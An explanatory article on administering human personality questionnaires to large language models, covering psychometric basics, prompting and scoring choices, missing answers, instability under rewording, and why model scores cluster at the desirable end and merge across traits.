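# Personality questionnaires given to large language models, and why their scores saturate

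## Personality questionnaires and what their scores mean in people

A personality questionnaire is a list of statements about oneself, such as "Am the life of the party", which a respondent rates as more or less accurate. A researcher then combines the ratings into scores for several traits. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people and have used them for decades to describe how people differ and to predict what they will do. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and scoring the answers in the same way. Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model's scores, and they take almost all of their terms from work on human respondents.

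### Items, ratings and scores

Psychologists call such a questionnaire a self-report scale and each statement in it an item. The quality they want to measure, such as extraversion, is the construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so psychologists infer it from the score.

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain website that opened in 1998 and holds over 3,000 questionnaire items, most of them by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Its sample questionnaire has 50 items, ten for each of five traits. Respondents rate how accurately each item describes them, from 1 ("Very Inaccurate") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). An answer on an ordered scale like this is called a Likert rating. The instructions tell people to describe themselves "as you generally are now, not as you wish to be in the future", and in relation to others of their own sex and roughly their own age, so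 a 4 on "Start conversations" is partly a claim about how one compares with other people.

Agreeing with some items, such as "Don't talk a lot", suggests low extraversion. Researchers reverse the answers to these reverse-keyed items before combining them with the rest. On a 1 to 5 scale, the score is 6 minus the answer. Suppose someone gives 4 to "Am the life of the party", 5 to "Start conversations" and 2 to "Don't talk a lot". The item scores are 4, 5 and 6 − 2 = 4. The IPIP scoring rules add these up, giving 13, whereas many researchers average them, giving about 4.3. The average is easier to read because it stays on the 1 to 5 scale, but the two methods are otherwise equivalent.

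According to IPIP, researchers can reorder the items or offer three or seven answer choices instead of five with little effect on human respondents' results.

### The Big Five

*Personality Traits and Career Role Enactment* defines a trait as an aspect of personality that is relatively stable over time, relatively consistent across situations, and different from one person to the next. A trait describes what someone typically does. In an example from *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, a person who is often talkative and assertive counts as more extraverted than one who is moderately so on average, even if the second, with enough motivation, could be more talkative and assertive than the first on a given occasion.

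The most common framework is the Big Five, a set of five broad traits that each cover several narrower ones. The items below come from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire.

| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Item that raises the score | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, interested in ideas | Have a vivid imagination | Am not interested in abstract ideas |
| Conscientiousness | orderly, diligent | Am always prepared | Shirk my duties |
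| Extraversion | sociable, talkative | Start conversations | Keep in the background |
| Agreeableness | warm, considerate | Sympathize with others' feelings | Insult people |
| Neuroticism | anxious, moody | Get stressed out easily | Am relaxed most of the time |

Trait names vary between questionnaires. IPIP calls openness Intellect/Imagination and scores neuroticism in the opposite direction, as Emotional Stability. The Big Five Inventory–2, another widely used scale, calls these traits Open-Mindedness and Negative Emotionality, according to Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*. Each trait also has a desirable pole, the end that people approve of, which matters more than the trait's name for interpreting a score. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) places this pole at the high end for openness, conscientiousness,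 extraversion and agreeableness, and at the low end for neuroticism.

The number five came out of a statistical method called factor analysis. The analyst takes the answers of several hundred people and computes the correlation between every pair of items. (A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) People who start conversations also tend to talk to many others at parties, so those two items correlate; neither has much to do with leaving one's belongings around. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that would produce the whole pattern. With a single factor *f*, the model for a person's standardized answer to item *i* is

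$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

where the loading $\lambda_i$ expresses how strongly the item depends on the factor and $e_i$ is whatever else went into the answer. Two items should then correlate at $\lambda_i \lambda_j$: loadings of .6 and .6 imply a correlation of .36. The analyst finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and adds a factor if one leaves too much unexplained. How many to keep is partly a judgment. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell found 11 factors in one study of trait ratings and 12 in another, while Donald Fiske's analyses of 1949 repeatedly gave five. Whatever their number, the factors describe how people in a sample differ from each other. If everybody gave the same answers there would be no correlations to analyze.

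### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a score: across the items of a scale, across repeated sittings, or across equivalent wordings. The usual figure for the first kind is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of item *i* across respondents and $s_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. In words, alpha captures how far the items rise and fall together from one respondent to another. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, the fraction equals 1, and alpha is 0. If all the items move in perfect step, with equal variances, the total has *k* times the summed item variance, and alpha comes out at 1.

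For items with equal variances, the formula reduces to $k\bar r / (1 + (k-1)\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between items. The ten-item Big Five scales at IPIP have an average inter-item correlation of .34, which gives an alpha of 3.4/4.06, or .84. The twenty-item versions have a slightly lower average correlation, .31, but a higher alpha, .90. Adding items raises alpha even if the average correlation stays the same, because the quirks of individual items cancel out. Repetition also raises alpha, so a scale of ten near-identical sentences would have an excellent alpha but measure very little.

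### Validity

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. A score is valid to the extent that it measures the construct it is named after, and there are different kinds of evidence for validity.

Content validity is how fully the items cover the trait. A conscientiousness scale with only items about tidiness would leave out diligence and keeping promises, however consistent the answers were. Structural validity is how well the pattern of answers matches the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. If there are five, a factor analysis should recover roughly those five, with each item loading mainly on its own trait. Predictive validity is how well scores predict something outside the questionnaire, such as how much a person talks in a day or whether they vote. This form matters most for anyone who wants to use a score to anticipate behavior, but it is also the one on which personality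 scales look weakest.

### Why asking people works, and how well

Self-report works in people for three reasons. First, respondents have witnessed nearly all of their own behavior and remember much of it. W. W. Norton's *Personality Data*, a textbook chapter, lists this first among the method's advantages. Second, respondents differ from one another, so a scale has differences to measure. Third, other people can check what respondents say, and the same chapter reports that people's descriptions of themselves generally match the descriptions others give.

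In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl compared people's ratings of their own behavior with recordings of it. Seventy-nine students rated how often they did each of 20 everyday things compared with the average person, and their friends and relatives rated them on the same things. The students then wore a small audio recorder for four days, and coders counted how often each behavior occurred in the sound clips. Self-ratings and ratings by friends and relatives both correlated with the recorded behavior at .26 on average, but the correlations varied widely by behavior. Self-ratings correlated at .55 for watching television but showed almost no correlation for talking one-on-one (−.06), for which ratings by friends and relatives correlated at .25. Vazire and Mehl concede that their behavioral measure has limited content validity, because helping someone or showing respect is harder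 to detect in audio than laughing or arguing.

Those ratings were about the same behaviors that were recorded. A broad trait is less closely tied to any one act, and its correlations with behavior are usually smaller. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that these correlations rarely exceed about .20 in humans, citing a literature that goes back to Walter Mischel's 1968 critique. At .20, a trait accounts for 4% of the variance in the behavior. Assuming normal distributions, a person in the upper half on the trait has about a 56% chance of being in the upper half on the behavior. That is nearly useless for judging one person on one occasion, but it can matter across large numbers of people. In *Big Five personality traits and voting*, Stahlmann, Hopwood and colleagues (2025) pooled 17 studies with 65,036 participants and found modest but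 robust correlations.

Correlations between traits and behavior remain modest even for hand-picked behaviors. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes an analysis of 200 everyday activities by Elleman and colleagues. For the ten activities most strongly tied to each trait, the average correlation ranged from .18 for emotional stability to .36 for extraversion. Selecting the top ten out of 200 inflates these averages.

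Part of the shortfall lies with the behavior and not with the questionnaire. A single act is an unreliable sample of what someone usually does, and unreliability on either side shrinks a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \cdot \text{rel}_y}$$

A true correlation of .40 between a trait and a behavioral tendency will appear as about .18 if the scale has a reliability of .84 and one occasion of the behavior has a reliability of .25 (an invented but plausible figure). Laboratory tasks may also have low reliability. A meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found that self-reported self-control correlates at about .10 with tasks meant to measure it, and low task reliability is one proposed reason.

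Trait scores therefore predict a person's average behavior over many occasions better than they predict single acts. When people log their own conduct several times a day, trait scores correlate with the average of those logs at .42 to .56. The logs are self-reports too, so some of that agreement may come from how people habitually describe themselves. Narrower questions also improve prediction. Kocielnik and colleagues report a correlation of about .47 in humans between stated intentions to perform one specific behavior and the behavior itself.

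### Yes-saying, good impressions and the ceiling

Psychologists have long known that answers depend on more than the trait being measured. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence. Questionnaires usually counter this with reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score. A respondent who answers 5 to everything gets a 5 on each ordinary item and a 1 on each reversed one, which averages to 3 if the scale has equal numbers of each. Many scales do not. In the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, extraversion has five items of each kind, so this respondent scores 3.0. Agreeableness and conscientiousness have six ordinary and four reversed items, which gives 3.4 on each. Intellect has seven and three, which gives 3.8, and emotional stability has two and eight, which gives 1.8, equivalent to 4.2 on neuroticism. Acquiescence alone therefore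 does not produce a flattering profile, because it makes the person look anxious.

According to IPIP, uniform answering can also reduce the variation in scores, which makes their correlations with other measures too low. This can happen when many respondents notice that consecutive items measure the same trait and give them all the same rating. IPIP therefore recommends spreading each trait's items throughout the questionnaire and alternating positively and negatively keyed items.

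Socially desirable responding means choosing the answers that look good by general social standards, whether or not they are accurate. It produces a flattering profile, and reverse-keying doesn't prevent this because respondents read the items. For example, answering 5 to "Sympathize with others' feelings" and 1 to "Insult people" both count toward a perfect agreeableness score. People who really are considerate give those answers too, so Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) reserve the term for the part of a favorable description that the person's actual character does not justify. A questionnaire on its own cannot isolate that part.

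The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable responding into impression management, in which people knowingly present themselves to an audience as better than they are, and self-deception, in which they believe their overly favorable account. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), he factor-analyzed the scales then used to detect desirable answers and found two main factors, best interpreted as these two components. He then compared anonymous answers with public ones. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most when others could see the answers, as one would expect if people adjust those answers for an audience. Paulhus recommended that researchers correct personality scores for impression management but not for self-deception. According to UBC's *Socially Desirable Responding*, his later work combined the two levels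 of awareness, deliberate and self-deceived, with two kinds of content, agentic (roughly, being capable) and communal (being good to others), to distinguish four styles of responding.

Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. An item such as "Insult people" is easy to deny, and if nearly everyone answers 1, the reversed scores pile up at 5 and no longer distinguish polite people from exceptionally polite ones. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* states the general psychometric principle that very easy or very difficult items do little to separate individuals. A ceiling can arise even when everyone answers honestly, if the respondents are a polite group and the items are too mild for them.

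### How language models are trained

A language model learns how to answer through several stages of training. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further, typically on examples of requests with suitable replies, to produce an instruction-tuned model that follows instructions and acts as an assistant. Alignment training, which often overlaps with that step, uses human or AI judgments about which of several replies is better to make the model helpful, harmless and agreeable to use. Most models are tuned to be helpful and avoid giving offense, which Okada and colleagues describe as a form of alignment with human preferences.

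## How a language model is made to answer a questionnaire

A language model only receives and produces text, so a researcher who gives it a questionnaire has to choose the wording around each item, a rule for turning the output into a number, and a way to handle output that contains no number. Two teams that make different choices can get different scores from the same model on the same 50 items.

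### The prompt

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, put items from IPIP into a fixed template. Each prompt contains a statement about the model in the second person ("You love to help others"), a question about how accurately the statement describes it, and five options from A, "Very Accurate", to E, "Very Inaccurate". The prompt ends with "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural continuation. A program converts the letters to numbers, from 5 for A down to 1 for E, which are then scored as they are for people.

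The items still describe human lives. "Know the answers to many questions" is a reverse-keyed agreeableness item in this inventory, presumably because the claim sounds boastful coming from a person, but it is close to an ordinary description of a chatbot. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues rewrote human-centered items to suit language models in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The models' answers varied about as much on the new items as on the old ones, so human-centered wording alone doesn't explain the instability.

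Researchers also choose the order of the options, which can affect the answer because a model may favor the first option or a particular letter regardless of the statement. They can check for this by reversing the options and asking again. A model that responds to the statement should pick the same option under its new letter, but one that habitually picks A will pick A again, which reverses its score.

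Most prompts also require the model to answer with only a number, letter or word, and many researchers enforce this by limiting the output's length. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, allow 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit makes scoring easy, but it leaves little room for a qualified answer such as "it depends", which might well be how the model would ordinarily reply to a question about its character.

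Finally, the prompt specifies whom the model should answer as. Shao and colleagues tell each model to answer as an AI system and give it a rule for applying human items to itself. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a short first-person biography, such as that of a vegetarian who likes swimming, and asks whether a statement is true or false of that person. Such a biography is called a persona prompt. The common instruction to be a helpful assistant is, strictly speaking, also a persona prompt, although researchers usually treat the answers given under it as the model's own.

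### Separate conversations or one long one

A researcher can put each item in a fresh conversation, ask the items in sequence with the earlier answers still visible, or send the whole questionnaire at once. Using fresh conversations prevents any answer from influencing another. The other two methods are closer to how people take questionnaires, but a long run of items makes it more obvious that a test is under way.

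Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, tried both separate and sequential questions on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a questionnaire about ten human values scored from 1 to 6. With separate prompts, GPT-3 rated every value as important. When the prompt included its previous answers, some values kept their high scores but others collapsed:

| Value | Separate prompts | Earlier answers visible |
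|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 |
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 |
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 |
| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 |

Miotto and colleagues prefer the second profile, because few people prize conformity and tradition as highly as self-direction and stimulation. The profiles probably differ because a model rates almost any value as important when the item is presented alone, but can keep its ratings consistent when its earlier answers are included. However, an early answer can then influence later ones. Tosato and colleagues found that reordering the items changed the answers only if the prompt included the conversation so far. Without that history, the prompt contains no information about the order of the items.

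### From probabilities to a score

A language model does not hold a single answer that it then writes down. For each position in the text it computes a probability for every possible next token, including the digits 1 to 5. Suppose the item is "Sympathize with others' feelings" and the five digits have these probabilities:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .01 | .02 | .07 | .30 | .60 |

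The expected score weights each answer by its probability:

$$1(.01) + 2(.02) + 3(.07) + 4(.30) + 5(.60) = 4.46$$

A researcher who takes the likeliest answer records a 5. This raises the score by about half a point, to the top of the scale, although the model hasn't changed. If all ten items of a trait had these probabilities, the trait score would be 5 under this rule and 4.46 under the other.

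Scoring only the most likely answer can also hide differences between models. A second model that gives probabilities of .01, .01, .03, .05 and .90 has an expected score of 4.82. This is noticeably closer to the ceiling than the first model's expected score, yet both models receive a 5. The rule sometimes lowers scores. With probabilities of .05, .10, .40, .35 and .10, the expected score is 3.35, but the most likely answer is 3. When the most likely answer is at one end of the scale, however, the rule can only move the score toward that end, and assistant models' answers usually lean toward the desirable end.

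Many studies sample answers instead. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most likely token, which amounts to taking the most likely answer. At temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, so in this example the average of many draws approaches 4.46. A few draws give only a rough estimate, because a single answer has a standard deviation of about .79. The average of five answers has a standard error of about .35, and the average of 100 has a standard error of about .08. *RealBehavior* (2023) asked each item four times at every temperature above 0 and settled the answer by a vote, which pushes the result back toward the most likely answer.

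*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares these rules on 32,000 answers in which eight models rated momentary states, such as how happy they were, from 0 to 9. It measures the spread of the ratings in bits, where 0 means every rating is the same and 3.32 means all ten digits are equally common. Depending on the state, the spread was 0.53 to 1.06 bits for the most likely digit, 0.85 to 1.54 for the expected rating and 0.87 to 1.69 for a sampled rating. The same arithmetic applies to personality items.

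Expected scores require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. They also ignore any probability outside the permitted answers. In Martorell and Bianchi's data, the digits held 99.9% of the probability on average, but as little as 72% for some answers, leaving up to 28% for other text.

### Refusals and missing answers

Sometimes a model answers with something other than a number. Miotto and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the HEXACO, a 60-item questionnaire that measures six traits, including honesty-humility. About 1.7% of its answers contained no usable number, mostly because GPT-3 replied in words, for instance that it "would not feel like panicking even in an emergency". Later models could fail to answer much more often. In *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024), GPT-4 completed the same questionnaire in only 8 of 150 attempts. The resulting profile is based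 on about 5% of attempts, and the others might have produced a different one.

When a model fails to give a valid answer to an item, Miotto and colleagues drop that item, so a trait score may be based on different items each time. Tosato and colleagues discard the whole run, which keeps the data complete but can eliminate many runs. If a model fails on 2% of items at random, only about 41% of its runs on a 44-item questionnaire will be kept.

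Shao and colleagues ask each item up to five times and keep the first valid answer. This produces scores even for items that the model usually declines to answer. A model that declines an item on 80% of attempts will still answer within five tries about two-thirds of the time (1 − .8⁵ = .67). Even so, 13.32% of items in their study of nine models went unanswered. The rate was 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and every model skipped more items in English than in Chinese.

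The models skipped some kinds of questions far more often than others. On the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, they left unanswered 27.44% of the items about emotional stability, such as being relaxed, and 24.89% of those about extraversion. For items about dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses, the rates were below 3.4%. A table of average scores hides these differences and makes a model that answered nearly everything look comparable with one that skipped a third of the questions.

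### Who the respondent is

Reliability statistics such as Cronbach's alpha need a sample of respondents who differ from one another. In human research, each respondent is a person. A researcher studying models has to decide whether the respondent is a model, a single run of one model, or a persona the model adopts, and the statistic means something different in each case.

Repeated runs of a language model resemble one person answering again and again more than they resemble a crowd, although treating each run as a respondent is convenient because a computer can produce thousands. *Who is GPT-3?* concludes that the model may represent a single test subject at a given temperature. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) reports a standard deviation of .14 for GPT-4 Turbo on honesty-humility, compared with .65 in a human sample.

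When researchers treat runs as respondents, alpha depends heavily on how they asked the questions. If they ask each item in a separate conversation, nothing connects the answers they group as one run, so the items vary independently from run to run and alpha is 0. This is true even if the model's average answers form a perfectly coherent profile. At temperature 0, every run is identical, so all the variances are 0 and alpha is undefined.

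The correlations return when the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. In Miotto and colleagues' data, with the same model and items, the correlation between achievement and power across runs was .17 with separate prompts and .92 with the earlier answers included. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that changing the temperature barely varied the answers to a survey about shopping recommendations, so they began each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model continue from there. The resulting respondents differ, but the differences start with an answer that the researchers supplied. High consistency in such data shows, at least in part, that the model continues from what is already in the prompt.

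Personas give a more natural sample. Vasiliuk and colleagues used 100 short biographies with each model and scored the answers on the MMPI, a long true/false inventory from clinical psychology. Alpha was mostly around .8, about the same as in people. They then added sentences describing a particular trait. For depression, for example, they described a bleak view of one's own prospects. In large instruction-tuned models, a strongly worded description moved the score in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. These models evidently connect the items with the right traits and can stay in character, but the results are little evidence of how a model with no biography in its prompt would score, or of whether such a score would mean anything.

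The remaining option is to compare whole models, which comes closest to what most people want to know, such as whether one chatbot is more agreeable than another. The sample is then small, and its members are related. Shao and colleagues tested nine models, and the two from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had nearly overlapping profiles, so counting them as two independent respondents would be somewhat misleading.

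### The case for reliable scores

In early results, GPT-3's average scores on the HEXACO were between 3.05 and 3.75 on all six traits, in the range of human averages. But Miotto and colleagues warned that the questionnaire was probably in GPT-3's training data, so its answers might partly reflect text about the test.

Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model had a stable personality. They gave each model their 120-item inventory once, at temperature 0. Since this left them without a sample of respondents, they used the standard deviation of the item scores within each trait. Someone with a stable trait should score similarly on all its items once the reversed ones have been flipped. For people, this standard deviation is about 1. BART, an older model without instruction tuning, had an openness score of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 2.00. On a 1 to 5 scale, this is possible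 only if half the item scores are 1 and half are 5, which is what a model produces if it picks the same extreme option every time and half the items are reversed. BART's moderate average therefore probably had nothing to do with the content of the items.

The paper concludes that two instruction-tuned models, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, show human-level consistency. Its figures support this only for Alpaca, whose standard deviations ranged from .87 to 1.08, compared with .99 to 1.06 for people. The range for GPT-3.5 was 1.22 to 1.76. GPT-3.5's openness score of 3.50 is close to the human average of 3.44, but its answers were far more scattered.

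The most influential case for reliability is *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, by Serapio-García and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They studied 18 models and argued that the larger, instruction-tuned ones give reliable and valid scores. Tosato and colleagues call the preprint the first rigorous psychometric validation of its kind, but add that reliability reached human levels only under specific prompt configurations. A human questionnaire that worked only with one set of instructions would still be usable, since every respondent could receive those instructions. But people talk to chatbots in many different ways, so a score that holds for one prompt may not tell them much.

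### The evidence of instability

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2024) concluded in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* that rewording the prompt or reordering the answer options changes a model's scores, though neither should.

Tosato and colleagues examined the problem on a much larger scale, but varied the order of the questions rather than the options. They collected over two million responses, mostly from models with openly available weights, ranging from 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire about manipulative, narcissistic and callous tendencies. The researchers gave each model the questions in 250 random orders, and in another experiment used 100 paraphrases of every question. They kept the temperature at 0 except when testing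 the effect of step-by-step reasoning, so random sampling could not account for the variation.

Larger models were more consistent, as Serapio-García and colleagues also found. But even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions. Showing the models their earlier answers made the large ones more consistent and the small ones less consistent. Paraphrasing made the large models' answers vary more than reordering did. Only four of the models in these two comparisons had 50 billion parameters or more, so the results for large models are based on a small sample. Asking models to reason before answering generally increased the variation, perhaps because different chains of reasoning lead to different conclusions.

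A model that answers a question with 5 in nine orderings out of ten and 4 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the questions varied independently, averaging about nine of them into a trait score would reduce this to roughly 0.1, which is small next to the differences between people. They may not vary independently, since one early answer can influence several later ones. Still, the paper's warning of sudden and dangerous shifts in behavior goes well beyond what this result supports. The finding is more damaging for the questionnaire itself, because reordering items affects models' results, whereas according to IPIP it hardly affects people's.

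### Stable when repeated, unstable when reworded

Both sets of findings can be true because repeating a question and rewording it test different things. A model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, apart from small technical variations. Repeating a question therefore samples from the same distribution again, while rewording it changes the input and therefore the distribution.

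If a paraphrase of the earlier item changed the probabilities to .02, .08, .30, .45 and .15, the expected score would fall from 4.46 to 3.63 and the most likely answer from 5 to 4. At temperature 0, the model would always answer 5 to the original wording and 4 to the paraphrase, so a researcher who only repeated the original would report perfect stability.

In general, the variance of an answer *x* across wordings *w* has two parts:

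$$\text{Var}(x) = \text{E}[\text{Var}(x \mid w)] + \text{Var}(\text{E}[x \mid w])$$

The variation in a model's answers has two parts. The first is the average variation between repetitions of one wording, and the second is the variation between the averages for different wordings. Repeating a single wording reveals only the first part. Lowering the temperature to 0 removes the first part but not the second, which may grow. In the example above, the averages for the two wordings are 0.83 points apart at temperature 1 and 1 point apart at temperature 0. A study can therefore make its scores look more repeatable without making them less dependent on the prompt.

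Shao and colleagues found that most models gave closely matching answers across five repetitions. A statistical classifier identified the model from one run's item answers 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, so each model's answers have some pattern that persists from run to run. But the scores and the share of unanswered items changed when the researchers used a second prompt with the same meaning and answer options. The changes were slight for GPT-5.4 and larger for several other models. The researchers ran the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, so changes to the models in between may account for some of the difference.

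## What it means for a score to saturate

If every assistant model rates itself close to 5 on agreeableness, the scores hardly distinguish one model from another, even if each model's answers are perfectly repeatable. Saturation covers three patterns that often appear together but can occur separately: averages near the desirable end of the scale, small differences between models, and several traits that rise and fall together as if they were a single trait. The invented scores below, for models A, B and C, show each pattern without the other two.

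| Pattern | Agreeableness of A, B, C | Conscientiousness of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Averages near the desirable pole | 4.5, 4.7, 4.9 | 4.6, 4.9, 4.6 |
| Small differences between models | 3.20, 3.25, 3.30 | 3.50, 3.55, 3.50 |
| Merged traits | 2.0, 3.0, 4.0 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.2 |

In the top row, all the models score high, but their scores still differ by up to 0.4 points, and the models with higher agreeableness scores are not the ones with higher conscientiousness scores. In the middle row, no model scores near the ceiling, yet their scores barely differ. In the bottom row, the averages are moderate and the differences are large, but the conscientiousness score adds no information to the agreeableness score because either one predicts the other exactly.

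High averages limit how much models can differ. On a 1 to 5 scale, scores with an average of *m* have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{(5-m)(m-1)}$. This maximum is 2 points at an average of 3 but only about 0.62 at 4.9. Reaching 0.62 would take an odd group in which 97.5% of the models score 5 and the rest score 1.

### Averages at the desirable pole

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, twice gave a series of questionnaires to seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3. They compared the scores with human norms from the original validation studies, and interpreted only the scales on which a model's answers showed at least fair agreement. On those scales, the models mostly described themselves in socially desirable terms, both as capable and as good to others. The models scored higher than people on agreeableness and conscientiousness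 and lower on Machiavellianism, a tendency to be manipulative and cynical.

A score above the human norm is favorable but not necessarily saturated. If people average 3.7 on a trait and a model scores 4.2, the model looks better than the average person but could still score higher. A score above the midpoint of the scale is even weaker evidence of saturation, and Shao and colleagues compare their nine models with the midpoint. The average profile was furthest above it for openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness, and concern for fairness and harm. It was furthest below for sadistic impulses, dominance, moral disengagement (roughly, excusing one's own wrongdoing), opposition to equality, willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others, and concern for purity.

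Most of the scales in that second list measure things people disapprove of, so a flattering answer lowers the score. The same is true of neuroticism and of the dark traits, which psychologists usually list as Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. These scales saturate near the bottom of their range instead of the top, which can make a uniformly flattering profile look varied. Suppose a model scores 4.6 on openness, 4.7 on conscientiousness, 4.2 on extraversion, 4.8 on agreeableness and 1.4 on neuroticism. The neuroticism score stands out, but it is just as flattering as the others. Reverse-scored as emotional stability, it becomes 6 − 1.4 = 4.6.

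### Small differences between models

The largest comparison of models comes from Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first assessed the content validity of five candidate Big Five inventories, checking whether the items describe language models appropriately. Items adapted for language models could reach a sufficient standard, but the original human items did not. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 model families. Because they had screened the items first, their results are less likely to be due to human-centered wording that doesn't suit artificial respondents.

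Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. If the scores as a whole had a standard deviation of 1 point, the part due to differences between models would have a standard deviation of √.03, or about 0.17 points. Two models picked at random would then typically be about 0.2 points apart.

A percentage like this can be low because the models are alike or because everything else varies a lot. If a model's score moves by a full point when the trait or the wording changes, a real and stable difference of 0.2 points between models will look negligible by comparison. The 3% figure is therefore good evidence that you can predict little about a score from knowing which model answered, but it is not evidence that the scores are at the ceiling.

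In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five inventory with roughly equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items. They separated each model's answers into a part that depends on what the items mean and a part that reflects a general tendency to choose high or low numbers. After they removed that tendency, the models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, so trait differences were small even though the averages were not high.

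Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item, which always averages to 3 on a fully balanced scale. A model that only partly takes account of an item's meaning will also average closer to 3 than it otherwise would. The result therefore doesn't show that the 56 models have moderate personalities. Most of them were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the result is also little guide to the averages of the largest commercial systems. It does show that "language models score at the desirable end" is too broad.

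Shao and colleagues found statistically significant differences between their nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions, after correcting for the number of tests. But models can differ significantly and still score almost the same, because the test compares the differences between models with the variation within each model. If one model averages 4.80 on every run and another averages 4.85, the test will easily detect a difference that wouldn't matter to anyone using the two chatbots. Some of the differences were clearly larger than this. The largest were in dominance, opposition to equality, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and many of the strongest contrasts involved Kimi-K2, a Chinese model.

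### Traits that merge

Zierahn and colleagues also found that the answers did not recover the five factors the inventory is meant to measure. Four of the traits collapsed into one, with correlations of .92 or more. Two traits that correlate at .92 share about 85% of their variance, so a second score adds very little to the first.

Traits can correlate strongly even when the models barely differ, because a correlation measures how consistently two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of how large the differences are. If three models score 4.60, 4.65 and 4.70 on one trait and 4.50, 4.55 and 4.60 on another, the correlation is 1, even though the models differ by at most a tenth of a point on either trait. In this study, the differences between models were small and the traits merged.

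Other work is consistent with this. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) cites *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that models' answers do not reproduce the structure expected in the people for whom the tests were written. In Shao and colleagues' data, traits related to helping others and staying calm formed one group, and dominance, moral disengagement and harmful intent formed a contrasting group. The natural interpretation is a single dimension running from good to bad.

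Plisiecki and colleagues' own results complicate that interpretation. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, on subjects as different as personality, coping, empathy and conspiracy beliefs, and sent each item in a separate request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the 45 scores that captures the most variation between models.

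The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, compared with 12.0% for the next one. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, it would have explained only about 8% by chance. Thirty-two of the questionnaires had correlations with it above .50 or below −.50. The correlation was .946 for a questionnaire about empathy, .929 for the HEXACO and .910 for an inventory designed to detect desirable responding.

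The method somewhat favors a dominant component. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to the main dimension on which the models' answers differed, even the HEXACO, which measures six traits. This removed any other differences before the final analysis. The 47.1% is the component's share of the variation in the 45 summary scores, and its share of the variation in individual answers would probably be lower.

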